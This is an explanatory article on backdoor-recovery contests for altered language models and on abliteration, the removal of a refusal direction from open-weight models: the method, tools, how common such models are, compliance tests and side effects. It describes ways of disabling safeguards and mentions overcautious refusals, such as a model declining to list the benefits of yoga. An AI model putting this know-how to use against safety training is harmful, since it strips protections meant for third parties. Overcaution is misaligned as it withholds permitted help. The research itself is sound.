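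*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how another entrant noticed the same characters and followed them up. Weeks of chatting with the models and comparing their activations had produced no useful leads, partly because any odd reply looks suspicious to someone hunting for a backdoor. On the last day, the entrant compared the weights of model 1 with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 and gave the tokens that stood out to Google's Gemini, which helped to identify the pattern. Model 1 then advanced a grid by one step, while model 2 interpreted the same grid as a drawing. This difference made it much less likely that the behaviour came from DeepSeek-V3 itself.

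For the warm-up model, the entrant exaggerated the difference between the altered and original weights. If W is the original and B the altered version, the new weights are

W + α(B − W)

At α = 1, this is the altered model. At around α = 5, the warm-up model began to recite the golden ratio without a trigger, and at α = 10 it wrote gibberish. Steering has a similarly narrow range between no visible effect and broken text. The method doesn't require guessing the trigger, but it requires the original weights. Running it on the DeepSeek models would have cost the entrant too much.

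### Controls, answer keys and unplanned findings

In several of these cases, testers needed the original model to tell what the alteration had changed. Lynch and colleagues could show what Microsoft's training had and hadn't removed because they could compare the altered model with Llama 2. Jane Street's entrants had to work out for themselves that the large models were versions of DeepSeek-V3. Many then reported behaviour that the original also shows, such as claiming to be Claude after the greeting "hello claude". If organisers name the original model, outsiders can check whether it behaves the same way before they submit a finding.

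Organisers can also provide decoys. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a post by the organiser of another contest, describes seven small models made from the same original. One demonstrates how the backdoor works, five are decoys and one has a live trigger that entrants must find. The decoys let people measure how often their method raises a false alarm. Before the launch, the organiser published a cryptographic commitment to the answer, which is a code that conceals the answer but would expose any later change to it.

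A contest's scoring rule affects what entrants try to do. In the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), teams had to make backdoors ineffective while keeping the models useful. Their score was the geometric mean of the two results, which discourages teams from making a model safe by ruining its usefulness. A team with 100 for removing the backdoor and 25 for usefulness would get 50, compared with 62.5 under an ordinary average. The winners scored 90.98 overall but only 76.21 on their weakest task, which a ranking alone would not have shown.

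An answer key is most useful for exposing confident mistakes. Without one, people would probably still accept Kruger's detailed post, which drew congratulations, as a solution. Jane Street has withheld the answers for models 2 and 3, which lets people keep searching, but outsiders cannot tell how close the failed attempts came or whether the planted behaviours still work as intended.

An answer key also covers only what the organisers planted. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that model 1 normally wrote login code that protected passwords by hashing, or scrambling, them. When a system prompt gave the year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030, the model's code compared passwords as plain text instead, but with 2026 it used hashing again. This wasn't the official trigger. It may be ordinary sensitivity to wording that the original DeepSeek-V3 shares, or it could be an off-target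 effect of planting the backdoor. A user would care about insecure code in either case. Jane Street itself reported one unplanned effect, that the warm-up trigger often worked on any mention of pi. Organisers would learn more from the same entrants if they accepted reports of unintended behaviour and checked them against the original model.

About 100 people knew that the two unsolved models contained backdoors, had the full weights and spent up to three months looking, but none of them identified either backdoor. So when an altered model is released to the public without a contest, a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that its maker changed only what the label describes.

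## Abliterated models: how refusal is removed and how far they have spread

Publishers of abliterated models usually mention the modification in the model's name, because that is what people are looking for. The method comes from a 2024 research finding. By 2026, Hugging Face hosted thousands of these models, and at least one company was selling access to its own.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues studied what happens inside a chat model when it refuses a harmful request. They tested 13 models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The developers had used different kinds of safety training, so a mechanism common to all 13 was unlikely to come from one company's training method.

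They compared harmful and harmless instructions, which gave many candidate directions for each model because every layer has its own averages. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best and changed the model least in other ways, then tested it in two ways.

First, they removed the direction and gave the models 100 harmful requests. The original models had refused nearly all of them, but the modified models refused far fewer and wrote unsafe replies. Llama 3 8B, for example, wrote a defamatory article about a US president that it had previously declined to write. Second, they added the direction and gave the models 100 harmless requests, which the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

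The first experiment indicates that refusal depends on the direction, and the second that the direction is enough to cause refusal. A badly damaged model might also stop refusing because it no longer writes sensible sentences. The researchers therefore scored each reply twice, by searching it for typical refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by having a separate model judge whether the content was harmful.

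They then built the change into the weights and tested the models on 159 requests from another benchmark. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% of them when given its standard system prompt and 79.9% without it. Written safety instructions could apparently restore much of the refusal that the edit had removed. Qwen 7B complied with over 70% with or without its system prompt, and the wording of the two prompts didn't fully explain the difference between the models. The higher figure matters more for a published model, because whoever runs it also chooses the system prompt.

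The finding also helps explain an older kind of attack, in which a user adds a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string lowered the reading along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that normally write to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. A prompt can therefore disable the same mechanism as a weight edit, although the researchers tested only one such string on one small model.

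### Whether there is only one

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for what it does. They didn't claim to know what it means, and acknowledged that it might represent harm or danger instead.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divided refusals into 11 groups, which covered unsafe requests as well as requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each group had its own direction, and the directions for safety and content rules were more similar to one another than to the rest. But steering along any of them had much the same effect, with the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. A possible reason, found using sparse autoencoders, is that the groups shared a core of refusal features. Other features, specific to each group, affected the style of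 the refusal.

The same paper found that some components of refusal remain after ablation. A single direction can therefore control refusal very effectively without fully capturing how a model represents it.

Refusing also seems to be partly separate from recognising harm. Orr (2026) tested abliterated models for the AI security company Alice in *One Pass to Break Them All*. The models often warned that the content was dangerous before providing it, so they could still recognise danger to some extent after ablation.

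### The researchers' case for publishing

Arditi and colleagues accepted that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards, but judged that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing open weights. Anyone with a model's weights could already remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study in the journal *Future Internet*, cites a team that used fine-tuning to strip most of the protections from a 70-billion-weight model for under $200. Arditi and colleagues' method cost less than $5 for a model of that size and needed no examples of harmful replies.

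They also expected a simple demonstration to help establish that current safeguards couldn't prevent the misuse of open models, which policymakers and developers needed to know. They considered the danger from the models of 2024 relatively low but warned that it could soon become significant.

Their argument is strongest for determined people, whom a $200 bill would hardly have stopped. It is weaker on how many other people would try once the method became cheap and easy. The history of uncensored models fits both points. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the number of these models was already accelerating in mid-2023, about a year before the paper, so hobbyists didn't need the refusal direction to get started. The largest growth came just after the paper, in the second half of 2024. But developers were also releasing many new open models then, and the study links several jumps in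 the count to such releases, so the timing alone can't show how much each contributed.

### From a research notebook to an automatic tool

Hobbyists took up the method almost immediately. *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (Labonne, 2024) explained it on Hugging Face's community blog on 13 June 2024. Labonne based his version on a notebook (a document that combines text and runnable code) by a developer called FailSpy, who had adapted the researchers' own notebook. He presented refusal as censorship that limits a model's flexibility, though he added that the technique "raises ethical considerations".

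His version still required a person to read sample replies and choose among the candidate directions. His edited model scored lower than the original on every benchmark he tried, and he trained it further to recover most of the loss. He also mentioned that FailSpy had used the technique for something unrelated to safety, making a model whose conversation was melancholic.

Heretic, a free program that appeared in 2025, automated the choices that Labonne had made by hand. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published on 31 May 2026, reports that Heretic can finish in a few minutes. Using it requires much less understanding of the process than following Labonne's tutorial. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that such work used to require a senior employee at a leading laboratory, but this overstates the change, because Labonne had published his tutorial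 two years before the article.

According to Orr, by March 2026 more than 17,800 people had starred, or bookmarked, Heretic on the code-sharing site GitHub, and there were 1,781 separate copies of its code. These numbers indicate interest among programmers, but they don't measure how many people ran the program or published the result.

Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, defends it on political grounds. He told NPR that AI models are tools for processing and retrieving information, much like search engines, and that because they are tools, some people will use them for crime. He objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. He argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent. Schwartz, who is far more worried about the spread of these models, agrees that some uses are legitimate, including cybersecurity research and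 catching criminals.

The word "abliterated" now covers more than the original edit. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes methods that remove several directions, and one that doesn't look for a direction but changes the weights so that harmful requests produce internal outputs more like those for harmless requests. Users therefore often can't tell from a model's label which alteration its publisher made.

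Weidmann ended his work on Heretic in November 2026, and others continue it.

### Abliteration.ai and paid access

Until recently, someone who wanted an abliterated model generally had to download and run it. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models on other companies' servers.

The start-up Abliteration now sells this kind of access through its website, Abliteration.ai. The company released its latest model on the Monday before 3 September, when the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported the release in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). It made the model from GLM-5.3, which the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had published with open weights the month before. The company says it removed refusal by orthogonalization, the weight edit that Arditi and colleagues described, and kept the original's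 abilities in reasoning, programming and working as an agent.

The company offers the model for offensive cybersecurity, testing other AI systems and similar work that mainstream models often refuse. 商傳媒 reports that the company's models don't write text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, and that they can't produce images or video. Removing a general refusal direction is unlikely to preserve refusals on just those two subjects, so the company probably blocks them separately, for example with a filter.

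Customers set the other limits themselves. On its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the company promises "AI that does what you allow and nothing you don't." Customers can write rules under which the service allows, refuses, rewrites or redacts a request, or passes it to a person. One example rule on the page blocks requests for help with harassing a colleague, but a customer who wants to harass someone has no reason to write it.

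The company could cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but it may not find out when it has reason to. It advertises that it keeps no data by default, and that the reason for each decision under a customer's rules goes to the customer's own logging system.

商傳媒 quotes two critics. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, fears a grey market for companies that want jailbroken models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objects to an American company selling dangerous capabilities without regulation. Both talk about what customers might do but offer no evidence of what customers have done so far.

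### Counting altered models

Several people have counted the altered models on Hugging Face, but their counts differ in what they include. The most recent figure is from *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the newsletter Transformer.

| Date of count | Source | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | NPR | Abliterated models | About 600 |
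| 9 September 2025 | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Repositories matching any of a long list of terms | 8,608 |
| March 2026 | Orr | Models tagged "abliterated" | Over 4,800 |
| May 2026 | NPR | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| July 2026 | Stokel-Walker | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | Over 6,500 |

The 2025 figure is the highest because its author searched most broadly. The search covered names, tags and descriptions, and its terms included "uncensored", "unfiltered", "jailbreak", "unrestricted" and "roleplay" as well as "abliterated". A model for role-play may still have all its safeguards. The study describes the 8,608 repositories (pages holding a model's files) as probably intended to weaken or remove safety training, but it doesn't establish that each one does. The table is therefore not evidence that the number of altered models fell between 2025 and 2026.

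NPR's two figures are the best evidence of growth because both cover only abliterated models. They imply a tenfold increase in about two years. NPR also cites the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center, a US research consortium, which found that abliterated models now outnumber models whose publishers removed safeguards by other methods.

Hugging Face held over 2 million models in September 2025, so even the broadest of these counts amounted to about 0.4% of the models on the site.

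### One model in many files

Most of these files are copies of models that someone had already altered. Others often publish compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. If one person uploads an abliterated model and another uploads four compressed versions separately, a search finds five repositories that all come from one alteration.

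In the 2025 study, 53.5% of the repositories contained files in GGUF, a format designed for ordinary home computers. One account hosted 1,593 repositories, or 18.5% of the total. Its owner had apparently been converting and hosting models systematically, including models that other people had altered. Nobody has published a count of distinct altered models, which would be much lower than any figure in the table.

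Compressed copies make the models easier to use. The most common model size in the study was about 8 billion weights, which fits on a mid-range graphics card, and compressed versions of such models can run on some phones. Compressed versions made up 47.5% of the repositories whose format the author could identify, but only 10.1% of downloads from those repositories. People mostly downloaded the full versions, so counting files exaggerates the importance of the many little-used copies.

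A few accounts also supply most of the downloads. Of the 1,303 accounts the study found, the five most popular supplied 60.6% of downloads and the top 20 supplied 85.8%. Most appear to belong to individuals or small groups.

Meta's Llama was the most common original model overall, but Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma have gained share. After 1 March 2025, Qwen accounted for 32.1% of new repositories in the main families, up from 16.6% before, and Gemma for 11.9%, up from 4.2%. The author suggests that people choose models that are capable, well documented and available in convenient sizes.

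### Downloads and users

Hugging Face recorded 43.1 million downloads in total for the repositories in the 2025 study, about 12% more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Neither number is a count of people. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and one person who runs a model on rented computers may download it again for every new machine. Other gaps lead to an undercount. Download figures were missing for 837 repositories, and the count excludes copies from other sites, copies that people pass on directly, and the use of altered models through services such as Abliteration.ai.

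The total also depends on the search terms. Orr gives over 3.5 million downloads for models tagged "abliterated" by March 2026, less than a tenth of the 43.1 million in the broader study six months earlier. If both counted downloads the same way, most of the 43.1 million were of other kinds of models, such as fine-tuned or role-play models. Citing the larger number as the audience for abliteration probably overstates that audience several times over.

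Downloads also don't indicate what people use the models for, because the conversations stay on users' own computers. Some developers require people to log in before downloading an original model, but altered copies on other accounts can often be downloaded without logging in. NPR found only anecdotal evidence of use, including criminal use.

### What the 80% figure measures

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* also tested whether altered models behave as labeled. Twenty of them complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models.

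DeepSeek R1 drafted the test's 50 requests, and the author revised them. Nearly all were plain requests without any jailbreak. GPT-5 classified the replies, and the compliance rate included partial as well as full answers. The author also classified 300 replies by hand, and GPT-5 agreed with him about compliance on 99.7% of them. Llama 3.3 70B, which he tried as an alternative grader, agreed on only 68.3%, so a study with a weaker grader could have reported a quite different result.

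The gap between 80.0% and 19.2% is too large to be explained by grading errors. But the 20 altered models had been changed by several methods, including fine-tuning and merging the weights of different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of abliteration alone. The five unaltered models also didn't include the original of every altered model, so the comparison doesn't isolate what each alteration did. One of the unaltered models, a DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%.

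The requests also varied. Some tested rules in the European Union or China, including Chinese rules on deepfakes and social stability, and unaltered models often answered these requests. A request that breaks a political rule in one country may be lawful in another. Compliance with harmful instructions, a category that included fraud, rose from about zero to over 75%, while requests for biased content showed the smallest increase. A single average hides these differences.

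Orr's test isolates the effect of abliteration better, because he put the same 110 requests, on subjects such as malware, phishing and weapons, to each model before and after. The five models with safety training complied with 5.8% of the requests before abliteration and 98.0% after. Orr counted partial answers as refusals, so the 98.0% counts only full answers. However, he tested only models of 8 to 30 billion weights and gave them no system prompt, and he works for a company that sells safety testing.

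### Answering and helping

Neither study checked whether the answers would have worked. Orr says he measured compliance, not whether the replies were factually correct or usable. He also limited replies to 512 tokens, roughly a page of text, which is too short for complete instructions on many of the topics he tested.

A model that no longer refuses still knows only what it knew before. In one experiment that Young cites, removing a direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another experiment, abliterated programming models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into code, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

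One of the 2025 study's more alarming results was that small altered models sometimes complied as often as models several times larger. But a small model that answers every request may still give worse help than a large one that answers half of them. Compliance rates are therefore a poor guide to which altered models are the most dangerous, and they will understate the added danger if future models refuse and comply at the same rates but know much more.

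Even the figures for refusal can be misleading. People who make abliterated models commonly report how many replies contain a typical refusal phrase, the simpler of the two scores that Arditi and colleagues used. This method can miss replies that avoid saying "I'm sorry" but still don't provide what the user asked for. In an informal comparison that Young describes, it found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while a language model acting as judge found more than 33. In Young's own tests, the two methods agreed on average but differed by about 7 percentage points for a typical model.

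### Whether newer models resist better

A developer of refusal-removal methods had reported that the original technique increasingly fails on new models. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found no uniform trend. After direction-based removal, the newer model in each pair retained between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one.

Researchers have also tried to make refusal harder to remove. One approach trains a model to give longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over more of the reply. According to Young, abliteration then reduced refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70 to 80% for ordinary models. Another approach removes the refusal direction at random during training, so the model learns to refuse without it. Orr notes that the models he tested had none of these protections. Such results tend to depend on the attack. Some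 defences against harmful fine-tuning looked promising until other researchers tried abliteration, which succeeded in 79 to 98% of cases, compared with 99% with no defence.

All of these defences are meant to protect the model's refusals. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less to reveal if someone disables its refusals. NPR reports that early research on biological weapons found this can reduce how often a model gives potentially harmful information.

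## What abliteration changes besides refusal

An abliterated model is supposed to answer more requests and otherwise be the same as the original. The company Abliteration, for example, says its version of GLM-5.3 kept the original's abilities. Anyone who uses an abliterated model for research or to make decisions relies on nothing else having changed. The best way to check is to compare the model with its original on tasks that neither would refuse.

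### A task on which the original models never refused

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had four models predict whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. He runs a simulated investment fund in which AI analysts write briefs on a company, other AI models debate it, and a "research director" model makes the decision. He kept the briefs and debates fixed and changed only the director model. Each model received the same prompts about 60 companies in each of 18 weeks, from March to July 2026, and answered each prompt five times, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model.

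Fafuła chose weekly share prices because their movements are close to random. No model could do well through skill, so a consistent difference between two models would reflect their inclinations. The director also had to state its confidence from 0 to 1, choose a horizon of one, two or four weeks, and write a one-sentence "confession" arguing against its own decision.

The models were Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and an abliterated version of each from huihui-ai, which publishes many such models. In a check with six sensitive prompts, the originals refused nearly every time and the abliterated models at most 17% of the time. On the share task, the originals never refused in 10,800 decisions. There were no refusals for abliteration to remove, so any consistent difference it caused there is an off-target effect.

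| Change from original to abliterated model | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the share would rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 words (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Words for risk and doubt, per 100 words | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
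| Words such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |
| Choice of the one-week horizon | −0.24 points (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 points (−46.5 to −37.5) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Fafuła calculated them by resampling whole weeks, because decisions from the same week depend on the same market news.

The increase in optimism is the best-supported result, because Fafuła predicted it in a plan he registered before collecting the data. The abliterated and original models were given the same evidence, so a rising market can't explain the gap between them. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

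Optimism didn't make the models better at investing, and none of them did better than simply holding the shares. For the 20 largest companies, trading on abliterated Gemma's predictions gained 0.57% a week when the market rose and lost 0.61% when it fell, while trading on the original model's predictions returned close to zero in both cases. The index of those companies rose 15.4% over the period, so someone who looked only at returns could have mistaken optimism for skill.

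The evidence on wording is weaker because Fafuła finalized his list of doubt words only after collecting the data. He had also predicted that abliteration would lead to fewer decisions with a confidence of 0.45 or less. Almost no decisions by any model fell in that range, so he doesn't count the prediction as confirmed.

### Why confidence rose in one model and fell in the other

Stated confidence was clearly higher in abliterated Qwen than in the original, and slightly lower on average in abliterated Gemma. The share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%, though Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data. If abliteration simply made models less cautious, both should have become more confident.

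A likely explanation is that the refusal direction overlaps with the direction for confidence, to a degree that differs between models. If the dot product of the two directions is 0.1, removing 2 units of refusal lowers the confidence reading by 0.2, whereas a dot product of −0.1 would raise it by the same amount. A model may also have a nonzero refusal reading without refusing, so ablation can change its behaviour on harmless tasks too.

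In *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, Cristofano (2026) found that the refusal direction in a small Qwen model had a cosine similarity of about 0.18 with a direction for coding and −0.22 with one for logic. Such overlaps arise partly because a direction found by subtracting averages captures every consistent difference between the harmful and harmless requests, including grammar and subject matter.

Fafuła didn't measure the overlap between refusal and confidence in his models, and suggests doing so as a next step. He attributes the reversal to the original models because the same publisher, huihui-ai, abliterated both. But huihui-ai has not fully published its procedure, so it could have edited the two models differently.

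### Differences that come from the files

A downloaded abliterated model can differ from its original for reasons unrelated to refusal, such as how each file was compressed. In a pilot study, Fafuła compared an original and an abliterated model that had been compressed with different programs, and abliteration seemed to remove the model's doubt. When he repeated the comparison with uncompressed files, Gemma's stated confidence moved in the opposite direction. The pilot models were also much less consistent, giving mixed predictions across five answers to the same prompt in 45% of cases, compared with 5 to 9% in the final study.

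During the main study, Fafuła also found that the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template, the file that arranges a conversation into the model's input. The template added stray brackets and line-break codes to the instructions, which he discovered by comparing the number of tokens each model had received. He discarded that model's results and collected all 5,400 decisions again with the original model's template. Someone who runs the abliterated model as supplied could get the faulty template too, and would have no reason to suspect it.

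Even with these corrections, the study is limited to one task, in Polish, and to models edited by one publisher. The optimism could also be part of a general tendency to be positive or agreeable, but establishing that would require a test outside finance.

### Knowledge, truthfulness and arithmetic

In 2026, an independent tester compared another of huihui-ai's models, an abliterated Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads at the time, with the original model. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, fell only from 84.44% to 83.78%. The largest loss in any subject group was 1.42 points, in the humanities.

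The loss was much larger on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about popular misconceptions, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. When the model had to choose the one true answer, accuracy fell from 40.27% to 34.52%, or 47 fewer correct answers. A second score, the share of probability the model gives to true answers, fell from 58.25% to 51.39%.

The publisher describes its edit as a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation", so a more careful edit might do less damage. But in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) saw nearly the same pattern when they abliterated Llama 3.3 70B with Heretic. The model's MMLU score fell by 0.7 points and its TruthfulQA score by 7.1. Abliteration may make a model more likely to agree with popular beliefs, or TruthfulQA may cover subjects close to those that models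 refuse to discuss. Neither comparison can distinguish between these explanations.

Losses in arithmetic can be larger. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested three models before and after abliteration with each of three tools, giving nine edited versions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the changes ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81. Seven of the nine versions stayed within about 1.5 points of the original. The standard error of each score was about 1.3 points, so noise could explain the small changes but not the largest loss.

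The largest gain and the largest loss both occurred in Yi-1.5-9B. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside a model. If so, the damage depends on which layers and directions an edit changes and how strongly, because other edits of Yi-1.5-9B barely affected its arithmetic. The results are too limited to rank the tools, since Young ran each one once per model, with default settings and very different amounts of computation.

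### How a good-looking summary can hide damage

A refusal count measures only the behaviour the edit was meant to change. Cristofano edited one 4-billion-weight Qwen model in two ways. One edit used the ordinary refusal direction, and he designed the other to spare abilities such as coding and logic. Both reduced refusals on the harmful requests he tested from 84% to zero, so they would look equally good to a reader who saw only the refusal counts.

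The two edits differed greatly in how far they moved the model's predictions from the original's. A common measure of this is KL divergence. If p is the probability the original gives to a possible next token and q the probability the edited model gives it, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of

p log(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the models agree completely. If the original model gives "yes" and "no" a 50% probability each and the edited model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02. If the edited model gives them 90% and 10%, it is about 0.51. Cristofano used a close variant of this measure and got 2.088 for the ordinary edit and 0.044 for the more selective one.

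But a low divergence can be misleading too, because Cristofano and many developers of abliteration tools calculate it only for the first token of a model's response. Two models can begin a mathematics answer with the same word and reach different results several steps later. In his 2026 study of newer models, Young found no correlation between first-token divergence and changes in ability across 56 edited models. A measure covering whole answers correlated with losses in ability, but only moderately.

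The two models that lost the most in that study, an average of 21.4 and 8.1 points across five benchmarks, had both stayed within Young's limit on first-token divergence. He made both with a variant of the edit that removed refusal more completely. The worse of the two, a version of Gemma 4 31B, lost 53 points on a coding test.

Averages can also hide losses in one area, so someone choosing a model for programming would need its coding score. None of the 42 edited models in Young's main comparison lost more than 4.2 points on average over the five benchmarks, but one, a version of OLMo 2 32B, lost 13.2 points on a coding test.

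When two kinds of words change in opposite directions, a combined count can suggest the wrong trend. Abliterated Gemma used fewer words for risk and doubt, but its use of "although" and similar words rose by more. Fafuła's combined count of doubt words and words like "although" therefore increased, which could be mistaken for an increase in caution.

### Edited models that do the job well

Abliteration does not typically cause large losses in ability. Average ability across Young's 42 models changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, and he considers differences of one or two points on a single benchmark to be within the noise. The edit also had a benefit, as needless refusals on 350 harmless prompts fell significantly in 41 of the 42 models. In the remaining model, the edit had failed to remove refusal at all.

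Wuhrmann and colleagues studied a workplace where such refusals are a problem, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Staff there use models on the court's own computers to translate and summarise documents. Criminal rulings can describe sexual violence and child abuse in detail, so some models refuse to process them or add unrequested warnings. The researchers, one of whom works at the court, took 100 passages from public rulings and made 5,200 test prompts in French, German, Italian and English.

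Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.8% of the time and added a warning 7.9% of the time. After abliteration, it never refused and added warnings 5.1% of the time. Three AI graders scored the abliterated model's translations only 0.01 to 0.09 points lower than the original's on a five-point scale. The abliterated model may have summarised more faithfully. A grader judged that the original omitted or softened sensitive details in 12.3% of summaries, compared with 3.7% for the abliterated model. Graders often disagreed about this, but the researchers also saw the original omit crucial details when they read summaries themselves.

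These results are compatible with Fafuła's. A source text largely determines what its translation should say, whereas predicting a share price from mixed evidence depends much more on the forecaster's inclination. An edit that changes a model's optimism could therefore change its forecasts a lot and its translations very little.

However, abliteration also made the model comply with more harmful requests outside the court's work. Its compliance rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. Another abliterated version of the same Llama model, which the researchers had downloaded, complied with 82.5%. This may matter little when a few clerks use the model only for translation, but it would matter if the court opened the model to the public.

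The court also had less drastic ways to reduce refusals. A one-sentence system prompt identifying the model as an assistant at the court halved refusals on a smaller set of prompts. Unmodified Qwen3 32B neither refused nor added warnings. Wuhrmann and colleagues favour abliteration for institutions committed to a particular model, but an institution that can switch models may not need it.

### Abliterated models as research stand-ins

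Researchers sometimes want to study behaviour that refusals hide. Young's 2025 paper lists simulations of human psychology, security testing and audits of bias as reasons to use an abliterated model. In work he later cited, a model's bias about Taiwan, which varied with the script used, remained after abliteration. But a researcher who tests an abliterated model to draw conclusions about the original is assuming that the edit didn't affect the behaviour being studied.

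Abliteration can greatly change some kinds of self-report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a version of Lindsey's experiment on whether models notice injected concepts. The original Gemma 3 27B reported an injected concept in 10.8% of trials. With the refusal direction removed, it did so in 63.8%, and the share of trials in which it also named the concept correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms in trials with no injected concept rose from 0% to 7.3%. Four other models gave similar results.

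The researchers think safety training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which suppresses reports that would have been correct. If they are right, the abliterated model reveals an ability that the original rarely uses. It would still be a poor guide to how often the original reports an injection. The abliterated model also became incoherent at higher steering strengths, so the researchers had to compare the two models at a lower strength than they used elsewhere.

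Removing refusal weakened another kind of self-report. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced models to give harmful answers and then asked them whether those answers were intended. Unedited models with at least 8 billion weights labeled forced answers as unintended more often than their own answers, though none did so reliably. Abliteration almost eliminated this difference in the six models the researchers edited.

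Nguyen and colleagues found that removing a random direction often reduced the difference too, so refusal may not be its only source. Anyone using an abliterated model as a stand-in can run the same check to help separate the role of refusal from the effects of editing a model at all.

It also helps to test the original model on every question it will answer. If the two models agree on those questions, the abliterated model's answers to the rest are more credible, though agreement on harmless questions doesn't guarantee that they are reliable. Researchers should also say exactly which file they used. The two abliterated versions of Llama 3.3 70B differed by 27 points in their compliance with harmful requests, so nobody could repeat an experiment from the description "abliterated Llama 3.3" alone.

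### Running an abliterated model as an agent

An agent is a model that acts or makes decisions with little supervision, so a change in its tendencies can affect what it does as well as what it writes. In Fafuła's task, abliterated Gemma predicted a rise in share prices in about 12 more of every 100 decisions than the original did. An agent with the same tendency might approve more purchases or underestimate the chance that a project will fail. His study doesn't establish that the optimism extends to such tasks, but an operator can't assume that it is limited to share prices.

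Changes in stated confidence are a particular problem because operators may use it to decide when a person should step in. If an operator had the agent ask for help whenever its confidence was 0.60 or lower, switching from the original Gemma to the abliterated version would have raised requests on Fafuła's task from 16% of decisions to 30%. With Qwen and a higher threshold, the switch could have reduced requests, because the abliterated version was more confident but no better at predicting prices.

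Abliterated Gemma's stated confidence was lower than the original's, but its decisions were no less consistent. Each of the four models gave the same prediction in all five answers in 91 to 95% of cases. Gemma's stated confidence was therefore a poor indicator of how it would act.

Before switching an agent to an abliterated model, an operator should give both versions the same past cases and compare their decisions, their stated confidence and how often they ask for help. General benchmarks won't reveal these changes. In Fafuła's study, the two Qwen models scored the same on every instruction-following check but differed by 42 points in how often they chose the shortest horizon.

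## Reports of misuse and confusion

The changes in optimism and confidence that Fafuła measured mainly affect whoever relies on the model, but most public concern about abliterated models is about harm to other people. The evidence for that concern consists of records of offenders using altered models, tests of what such models will answer, and warnings about what might happen. These are easy to confuse because news stories about warnings often cite tests, and studies of use often include unaltered models.

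### Offenders and the services they use

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of actual use. The researchers looked for uncensored models on Hugging Face and then for the services that ran them. The site had about 700,000 language models in 2024, too many to test when each takes at least ten minutes to install. Many download pages don't mention whether the model has safeguards, but they often list the model it was built from and the data used to train it. A model trained on a collection of toxic replies is probably uncensored, even if its page doesn't mention this.

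Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and linked each one to the models and data sets it came from. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safeguarded, based on their descriptions. They also turned every page into a list of numbers, h. A neural network then computed a new list for each model v from its neighbours u:

h'ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤWhᵤ

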